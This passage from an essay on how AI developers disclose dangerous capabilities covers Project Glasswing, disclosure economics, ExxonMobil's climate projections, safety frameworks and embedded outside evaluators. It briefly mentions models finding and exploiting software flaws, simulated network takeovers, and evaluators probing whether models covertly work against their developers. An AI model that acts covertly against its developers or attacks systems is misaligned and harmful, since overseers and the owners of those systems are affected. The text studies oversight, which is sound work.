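In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed extending the practice to AI. Dual-use capabilities can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Under their proposal, developers and outside testers would report evidence of such capabilities to a central coordinator in the United States. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, such as the government agencies responsible for the threatened area, to give them as much time as possible to respond.

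The comparison with software is limited because nobody can patch a capability out of the models that other companies will build next year. Defenders have to change the things those models might attack instead. Fixing a software flaw weakens the reason for secrecy, but no equivalent repair would show the coordinator of a capability warning that it is safe to inform the public. The warning can therefore stay confidential indefinitely unless somebody sets a date for releasing it.

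Developers can also practise tiered disclosure, as OpenAI did with Astra, under fixed rules about who learns what. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose one version in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Governments would receive everything, including plans for current and future training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and of the measures against them, but no commercially sensitive details about how a model was built. A developer would get other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

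Kolt and colleagues write mainly about officials and specialists, so their scheme would do little for the manager of a small hospital. Charnock and colleagues include a public tier of high-level summaries, which would cover what most people can use as long as the summaries include how serious the danger is. But a developer can use tiers to hide whatever embarrasses it, so someone outside the company needs enough access to check the summaries against the full results.

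### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic combined these methods in April 2026. It was already using Claude Mythos Preview internally and had found that the model was exceptionally good at discovering software flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced the model, said the company did not plan to release it generally, and introduced a programme that gave selected defenders access.

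Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that other developers would soon have similar models. It described a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed, one of them 27 years old, and gave defenders advice. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it also published a 244-page system card, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling. Together, these gave the public a fuller warning than OpenAI's first statement about Astra did four months later.

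Anthropic withheld the model and the details of almost all the flaws it had found. It said that over 99% of the flaws still had no patch. For many of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work back from the hash to the document, but anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it matches. Anthropic can then prove what it knew in April. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether a flaw is serious.

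Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had been using it for several weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and discussed the model with American officials. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare. In it, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

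By 22 May, defenders with access to the model had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic and its partners rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its important systems and considered 400 of them serious.

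Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was a harder case. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

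More time helped only a little. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) counted 97 patched flaws of all severities by 22 May. By 2 November, nearly seven months after the first announcement, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, about one for every eight reports. The true number of patches is probably higher, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it. An early warning helps much less when the people who receive it already have more work than they can do. Anthropic responded with money as well as information, announcing a $35 million fund for open-source security in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

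People outside the company disagreed about the project. The programmer Simon Willison supported it on the first day in a blog post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

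AISI provided some independent evidence for the warning. According to Anthropic, the institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. This doesn't refute Schneier, since carrying out an attack and finding new flaws are different skills. His complaint about trust is harder to answer. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so some of the best evidence for the warning has to stay secret for months.

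Anthropic could still have published consistent totals. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger almost five months into the project. The ledger listed only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%, as fixed. That percentage is a little unfair, because most of the findings were candidates that nobody had yet reported to a maintainer. His other results are more awkward for Anthropic. Its dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, about twice as many as the ledger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

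Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If others were finding the same flaws, attackers could too, so secrecy protected users only for a while. It protected them best when a partner could repair its own software quickly, as Mozilla did.

Most organisations were never partners. In June Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it had offered Mythos Preview to about 200. In October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Until then, a hospital outside the project had the public warning and some advice, such as installing updates faster, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good records of network activity. Anthropic admitted that the advice was not new, but the hospital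 could follow it without knowing about any unpatched flaws.

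## Why companies stay silent, and why they sometimes exaggerate

Anthropic told the public about Claude Mythos Preview when it could probably have kept quiet. Some economic theory suggests most companies would do the same even without a duty to warn, because outsiders would assume something worse than the truth if they stayed silent. But this holds only if outsiders know a company has something to disclose, and with AI they often don't know. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to say nothing. Because a dangerous AI capability is often a valuable one, they sometimes also have reasons to sound more alarmed than their evidence justifies.

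### How silence can give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the theory with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie, but he can be vague. If he says a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. So he does best by stating the number.

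The same reasoning applies to danger. Suppose AI models range in danger from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. Each developer knows its own model's level and can prove it, and customers prefer safer models. If every developer stays silent, customers assume the average, 0.5, so every developer whose model is below 0.5 gains by publishing its result. The remaining models now average 0.75, so developers with models between 0.5 and 0.75 publish too. The average among the rest rises to 0.875, and so on. In the end, only the developer of the most dangerous possible model has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer the danger from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

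*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who may hold back facts about a product but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when he is holding something back, she should assume the worst, so he should tell her everything.

Grossman was especially interested in a new product with a single seller. A frontier developer with a capability that nobody else has is in roughly that seller's position. Even this seller has to tell the truth if buyers can easily check his claims. Buyers can count apples, but as Grossman points out, a patient can't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's score on a public test is closer to the number of apples, while its assurance that a model is safe is closer to the doctor's claim.

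### When nobody knows whether a company has tested

Buyers in these examples know that the seller has the information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are still reluctant to release some of what they know. His answer, which Smith sets out in full in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that a manager may have no information and cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

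To see how much difference this makes, keep the scale of danger from 0 to 1, but suppose that a developer has tested its model only with probability q. A developer that has tested publishes any result below some threshold t and hides any result above it. The silent developers then include all those that never tested, whose average danger is ½, and those that are hiding a result, whose average danger is (1 + t)/2. The average for the whole silent group is

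[(1 − q) × ½ + q(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)] = (1 − qt²) / (2(1 − qt))

This average is what outsiders will believe about any silent developer. A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing, after which people believe t, and staying silent, after which they believe the average. Setting the two equal gives

qt² − 2t + 1 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is

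t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

| Chance that a developer has tested (q) | Results it hides | Share of tested developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | above 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 99% | above 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

Developers hide the most dangerous results, which are the ones the public most needs. When the chance that a developer has tested its model (q) is 50%, outsiders assume a danger of 0.59 for every silent developer, but the true average among those hiding a result is 0.79. As q rises, fewer developers gain by staying silent, and those that stay silent look much more suspicious. At 100%, every developer discloses its results, as Grossman predicted.

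When the public knows that developers test their models, developers therefore face some of the same pressure to disclose results that a duty to warn would create. Outsiders can assume that a major developer has tested a released model for its skill at hacking, so a system card with no results on hacking would look odd. But outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, let alone that its developer has tested it, so the company's silence gives them no reason for suspicion. A developer could easily change this by announcing when it has finished training and testing a model, even if it withheld the results for the moment, because people would then notice if the results never came.

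Unravelling also requires an audience that can punish silence. In the economists' examples, the people at risk are the customers, who pay less for a product they distrust. But a hospital that fears an AI-assisted attack may buy nothing from the developer, in which case it can't punish silence by taking its business elsewhere. The developer's customers may not mind that a model is good at hacking, and some will pay extra for it.

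### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

Requiring companies to publish bad results can backfire, because a company that has to publish whatever it finds has less reason to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

The numbers above show how. Suppose that q is 50% and disclosure is voluntary. Outsiders assume a danger of 0.59 for a developer that hasn't tested. A developer that tests can publish a result below 0.59 and hide one above it, so outsiders will on average assume

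t − t²/2 ≈ 0.41

Testing improves the developer's expected reputation by about 0.17. But if the law required developers to publish every result, and the authorities could enforce it, silence could only mean that a developer hadn't tested, and outsiders would assume a danger of 0.5. The danger they assumed for a developer that tested and published would also average 0.5, so the developer would gain nothing by testing and would have to pay for the tests.

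Polinsky and Shavell use a richer model, in which a company that must disclose its test results still gains from testing because it can set a better price once it knows the risk. But it always gains less than it would if it could hide bad results. They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the circumstances.

This objection to a duty to warn is weaker than it appears. In their model, voluntary disclosure can be better because companies test more and so publish more good news, which helps people buy products that are safer than they thought. But a warning is bad news, and under voluntary disclosure companies withhold the worst of it. Extra testing could still help if a company responded to a bad result by quietly adding safeguards, but a hospital can't prepare for a danger the company has kept secret.

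Polinsky and Shavell also argue that if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should require them to publish the results, because the duty to publish could no longer discourage testing. In practice, governments control testing only in part. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test a mattress against a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to check whether the smoke is poisonous.

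A rule for AI could have similar loopholes. If it required developers to test whether their models can break into networks, a developer could make its model look weak by giving it poor tools and little time. The rule would have to cover the quality of the test, and regulators would have to know enough to judge it.

The risk that a duty to publish will discourage testing probably varies by danger. Developers have commercial reasons to measure how well a model writes and repairs software, which also tells them a good deal about its skill at hacking. Testing whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon is expensive, and nobody can sell the result, so developers would be most tempted to skip tests of that sort.

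At least one other dangerous industry offers a precedent. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's system for governing nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted while companies followed the formal procedures.

### The pressures on AI companies

Even a developer that everyone knows has tested its model may stay silent if speaking is costly. Smith explains this with a model that the economist Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. On the scale of danger used above, suppose that publishing any result costs a developer as much as a rise of c in the danger that people attribute to it. Developers then hide every result above

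t = 1 − 2c

If the cost of publishing, c, is 0.1, developers hide results above 0.8, and if c is 0.5, nobody publishes anything. Even a small cost suppresses the worst results, because a developer with a very dangerous model had little to gain from publishing.

Protecting trade secrets is one reason for an AI company to stay silent. Smith cites research showing that companies frequently black out parts of the contracts they have to file with the SEC. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are similar. Smith's lecture also suggests that a company likes to announce good news that applies only to itself, because it discourages competitors, but keeps quiet about good news that competitors could also use. If a developer discovers that a capability appears in any model with enough computing power behind it, publishing the discovery lets every rival know that it can get the capability by buying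 more computing power. But defenders need this news most, because it means the capability will soon be common.

A reader who sees a blacked-out passage can't tell whether the company is protecting a secret or hiding something embarrassing. METR could tell, because it had read the passages before Anthropic removed them.

Fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to stay silent. In American cases over medicines, medical devices, cars and tobacco, plaintiffs have accused manufacturers of concealing dangers they knew about. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of Guidant, a medical device maker whose own papers showed that it had considered warning doctors of hazards. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases similarly rely on the claim that OpenAI's staff had discussed the future attacker's account months before the shooting. A cautious lawyer might conclude that staff should write down as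 little as possible.

Kierans and colleagues argue the opposite. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers about the nuclear industry and found that thorough records of how a company manages its risks can greatly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Both views may be right about different companies, since good records help a company that acted on what it knew but hurt one that didn't. If so, the fear of lawsuits will mainly silence companies that knew about risks and failed to act.

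In theory, strict liability could reverse this pressure. It makes a company pay for the harm its product causes, even if the company was careful. Polinsky and Shavell point out that such a company wants customers to know about even serious risks, because careful customers have fewer accidents for it to pay for. An AI developer that had to pay for every attack on a hospital would want hospitals to be ready. But current law mostly doesn't make developers pay in this way, and victims often can't trace an attack to a particular model.

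A warning can also invite regulation, but there is little evidence that fear of this keeps AI companies quiet, and some evidence against it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for rules, while ABC News reports that President Trump sees no need for new ones and has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. A public warning is therefore unlikely to lead to a strict new federal law soon, and companies may have more reason to worry about annoying the administration. Trump has also made deals with technology companies that tie the economy more closely to their success, which gives officials reason to dislike bad news about AI.

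A share offering gives a company another reason to be careful about what it says, because American law restricts publicity before a company sells shares to the public and bad news can lower the price. But the recent evidence doesn't show that an offering keeps companies silent. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes two weeks around the start of June in which both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models so far, and confidentially filed to go public.

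General warnings of this kind do a company little harm, because investors have heard them before and every competitor faces the same danger. A securities offering is more likely to make a company delay specific news, such as a test result that will hold up next month's release. Outsiders can't easily tell when a company delays disclosure, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

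Finally, companies may worry that speaking together would break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply. After Amodei called on the industry to slow down, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote in Law360 about the antitrust risk of safety pacts between AI companies. The risk is real for an agreement to delay new models, which would leave customers with fewer products to choose from, but much smaller for a joint statement that certain attacks have become possible, which wouldn't limit supply. The worry has not stopped companies from talking to each other, since OpenAI's representatives told reporters in September that they had discussed a pause in development with Anthropic, Google and others. Antitrust law also gives a company no reason to avoid warning the public on its own.

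Trade secrets and lawsuits are the best-supported explanations for silence, but even for these, most of the evidence comes from other industries. Companies seldom leave a public record of why they said nothing, and the records that do come out often appear decades later.

### What ExxonMobil knew

The oil company ExxonMobil is an example. In 2015, journalists found internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned its executives about global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes later measured how accurate the company's private knowledge was. Of the 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications they reviewed, 12 contained projections of future temperature. These dated from 1977 to 2003 and included 16 separate projections, 12 of them from models that the company's scientists had built or run, often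 with outside researchers.

Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. They also repeated the comparison, allowing for wrong guesses about how much carbon dioxide people would emit. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched independent scientists' projections within the margin of error.

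A vague projection can pass this test easily, because a wide interval is likely to include zero. So they also calculated a skill score, which one can write as

skill = 1 − (error of the projection) / (error of assuming no warming)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no warming scores 0%. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67% to 75%, so their errors were a quarter to a third as large as the errors from assuming no warming.

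In public, the company's leaders spoke differently. Fortune (2023) reports that Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation". In 2013 his successor called the models "not competent".

ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that people who say "Exxon Knew" are wrong in their conclusions. According to Scientific American, he also said the company had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers public. Supran, quoted in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), called the results "the nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim that its critics had falsely accused it.

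Supran and Oreskes disclose in the paper that they have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against the industry. This is a reason for caution about their account of ExxonMobil's motives, but it matters less for the comparison with real temperatures, which anyone can repeat.

Spitler's reply is partly right, and it shows why publishing isn't the same as warning. Specialists could read ExxonMobil's papers in scientific journals while a much larger audience heard its chief executive dismiss the science. OpenAI did something similar but much milder when it reported Astra's supply-chain attacks only deep in a system card. It was milder because OpenAI didn't attack anybody's research.

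The parallel with ExxonMobil fails in three ways, the most important being that ExxonMobil didn't know much more than others did. Supran and colleagues found that it knew as much as academic and government scientists. Those scientists could warn the world without the company's help, and they did. But no outside scientist can test a frontier developer's unreleased model without permission. The developer's silence can therefore do more harm than ExxonMobil's, at least while it is the only company with the capability.

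The warming that ExxonMobil's scientists projected took decades to arrive, so a few years of public confusion still left time to act, though less than there could have been. But the window for adapting to an AI capability may last only months.

AI developers also have different incentives from oil companies. An oil company has no commercial reason to exaggerate global warming, since warming the planet doesn't sell more petrol. But a model that can break into a well-defended network is impressive technology that customers will pay for, so its developer has a commercial reason to exaggerate its dangerous capabilities.

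### When alarm pays

Critics say that AI companies gain from alarming people in several ways. The simplest is advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. Bruce Schneier thought Project Glasswing was good publicity for this reason. The same claim can attract investors, who want shares in whichever company is furthest ahead. Alarm can also lead to rules that established companies can follow more easily than new ones.

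In September, ABC News said that both companies could gain from their warnings because they wanted to influence policy before the American midterm elections, and because they and their investors stood to make a great deal of money from selling shares. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, had resigned that month in a public post calling for a pause in development. The companies used his post to advertise their own safety work when they needed new capital.

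Sarah Shoker, who objected that talk of existential risk pushes present dangers aside, thinks this suits the companies. In her view, they are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than the pollution from data centres, mass surveillance or the hacking incidents they have already caused. On the other side of the debate, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

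The companies have responded to some of these criticisms. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, speaking for OpenAI, said the company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

Anthropic's reply is a good answer to the suggestion that it invented its concern to sell shares, but it doesn't show that regulation would hurt Anthropic, which could have benefited from the same policy for years. OpenAI's reply is stronger in one respect, because a pause costs money. But Bourgeois was also describing a company that sets its own safety terms, which is one of the critics' objections.

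The charge about rules is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a law required every developer to spend $50 million a year on testing. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year, but half of revenue for a new company that brings in $100 million. Established companies could therefore welcome a law that costs them money if it burdens their future competitors much more. Legislators can avoid most of this effect by applying the law only to developers of the most capable models, which are expensive to build anyway. The charge is stronger when companies help write the details of a rule than when they only say that a danger exists.

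Sacks and Shoker can't both be entirely right about the effect of the warnings. If alarm leads to a real slowdown, it hurts the companies badly, and if it only draws attention away from other issues, Sacks has little to fear. Reassurance can also be self-interested. A venture capitalist who calls the danger imaginary has at least as much reason to want to be believed as a chief executive who calls it real.

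None of this shows whether a particular warning is true, since even a locksmith who profits from talk of burglars may be right about them. But a motive to exaggerate does reduce how much anyone should learn from the warning. Suppose that a hospital manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into her network. She believes that the company would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem, a warning should raise her estimate to

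(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

Now suppose she decides that publicity is so valuable to the company that it would give the same warning 60% of the time even if there were no danger. Her estimate should then rise only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

People learn very little from a warning that a company would probably have issued even if the danger weren't real, though it might still justify a minor precaution. To be believed, a company has to say or do something it would have been unlikely to say or do if there were no real danger.

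### What makes a warning credible

One way for a company to make an announcement believable is to pair it with a costly signal, an action that would hurt the company more if it were bluffing. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that many economists assume nobody will believe an announcement without such a signal.

A developer can show that it believes its own warning by delaying a release. Suppose the delay would cost $500 million in sales, and a convincing alarm would bring in $300 million in publicity and investment. If the model is harmless, the developer would lose $200 million by raising the alarm and delaying. If the model is dangerous, releasing it on time would cost, say, $400 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Delaying avoids that loss, so its net cost is only $100 million, and the $300 million from the alarm leaves the developer $200 million ahead.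 In this example, only a developer that believes in the danger would choose to delay.

A delay does not show that a company's warning is sincere if the publicity is worth more than the lost sales, or if the company would have had to delay anyway, perhaps because it was short of computing power. Outsiders therefore need to know how much the company lost by delaying. Even a real loss is better evidence that a warning is sincere than that it is right. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, for example, is good evidence of his sincerity because he gave up a job at one of the most successful companies in the world.

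Outside verification checks more directly whether a warning is true. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a company could publish its test results and have a reputable independent body confirm them. When AISI reported that Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its simulated network, hospitals no longer had to rely on the word of a company that might profit from the claim. But the tester must be able to publish results the company dislikes, and must not depend on the company for its next contract.

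Verification works better against exaggeration than against silence. A tester can confirm that a model did what its developer claims, but confirming that the developer has found nothing else is much harder. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't do this at all, because it can't discover everything a company knows, while a government can compel testimony under oath. Outside testers who see only the models and results a company chooses to show them could confirm every warning it gives and still miss a danger it hasn't disclosed.

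A company also becomes more credible by making predictions that people can check. ExxonMobil's scientists projected warming in degrees per decade, so Supran and colleagues could check their projections decades later. In June, Anthropic similarly said it expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Anyone will be able to judge that by June 2027, although people may argue about what counts as comparable. Altman's remark that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" is harder to credit because no result could show that he was wrong.

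The skill score that Supran and colleagues used on temperatures would also work for capabilities. Suppose that a developer's current model solves 10 of 100 difficult hacking challenges. The developer publicly predicts that its next model will solve 20, and it solves 25. The prediction was wrong by 5, while somebody who expected no change would have been wrong by 15, so the developer's skill score is

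1 − 5/15 ≈ 67%

One good forecast could be luck, but after several, defenders would know roughly how far to trust the next one. If a company regularly exaggerated, its score would fall.

A developer can reassure people about both silence and exaggeration by agreeing in advance to publish specific results on set dates. It can then no longer time a warning for when it would be most profitable, such as the month before a share sale. If a date passes without a result, people will know to ask why.

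## What companies have promised to disclose, and what they have disclosed

Frontier developers have promised since 2023 to publish what their tests find, though they have seldom said exactly which results or by what date.

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to publish a report on the safety tests for every significant new model they released, including tests for dangerous capabilities to the extent they could publish those responsibly. The promise had no deadline and applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. A company didn't have to publish anything about a model it kept for its own use, whatever the model could do. The companies also agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments.

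At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to tell the public how it was carrying the framework out. A company could withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit of disclosure. It would give more detail to trusted parties, such as its home government, "as appropriate". These promises applied long before a model's release, but they concerned procedure, so a company could keep them all without publishing any test results.

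Four more companies joined later. Ten months after the Paris deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. The nine elements METR compares include capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, but not telling the public about a dangerous capability.

### What the safety frameworks promise

The terms below for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are as of late 2025. Anthropic's come from version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026.

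| Company | What it would share | When | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests run, results for each tracked danger, reasons for deploying | At major deployments | The public, with redactions |
| Anthropic | A risk report on its models, the threats they pose and its safeguards | Every three to six months | The public, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind | Facts about the model, possibly with test results and planned safeguards | When a model reaches a threshold and poses a material risk that safeguards don't cover | Government authorities |
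| Meta | Model cards and research papers | With releases | The public |
| xAI | Benchmark results | At major releases | "Relevant audiences" |

Google DeepMind's promise comes closest to a duty to warn, because it depends on the danger rather than on a release. But the company says only that it aims to share the information with the government, which might not tell anyone else. Google DeepMind also judges for itself whether its safeguards cover the risk. If it decides they do, the promise doesn't require it to report anything, even though the model is as capable as before.

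Anthropic's reports don't depend on a release either, since they are due on a regular schedule. But if they appear every six months, a danger discovered at a random time would wait three months on average to be reported, and six at worst. Open models may need only four to seven months to catch up with a closed one, so a hospital that relied on the reports could lose much of its time to prepare. Anthropic can disclose a danger sooner, as it did voluntarily with Claude Mythos Preview.

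xAI promises the least. It lists benchmark results, and even the share of its code that AI writes, as things it "may" publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similar wording in most of the twelve frameworks. Companies wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about decisions as important as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would have the final say.

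A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone else's approval. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after Astra came near the Critical level for cybersecurity. The timing was sensible, since events had overtaken the old rules. But Stelling and colleagues object that companies don't log their changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework. They found that some commitments had grown weaker with no clear justification.

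Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Unusually, OpenAI promises to announce any such change publicly before making it. The announcement would itself be a warning, since people would learn that two companies had become less careful.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. A safety case might stop a company from making a mistake that it would otherwise have described months later, but it does not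 warn the public if only the company reads it.

Developers can also warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This kind of sharing is useful when someone finds a way to defeat safeguards, because the other companies, unlike the public, can block it. Hospitals and software maintainers aren't members, so they depend on a company choosing to tell them separately.

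### Letting outsiders in

Under all these promises, the company still chooses what the public learns. In September 2026 some companies offered to give up part of that control. On 12 September Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and within hours Altman agreed that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to bring in external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

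Evaluators inside a company can see problems that a test at release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

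Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing what they cover.

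Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Accenture's difficulty is its commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic pays it for evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a lab should evaluate it from inside.

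Within a month of that announcement, METR used its freedom to criticise the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, and companies rarely publish such criticism of themselves.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish what it learns.

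The terms for Apollo are the most detailed. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the rules. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after establishing it independently or getting OpenAI's formal confirmation, and it can report a refusal to confirm.

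The rule about employees matters because much of what insiders know doesn't appear in test results. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

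Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but few employees work under such rules. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. But he notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord asks for less, so OpenAI may well have kept it, and can point to it even if it fell short of the pledge.

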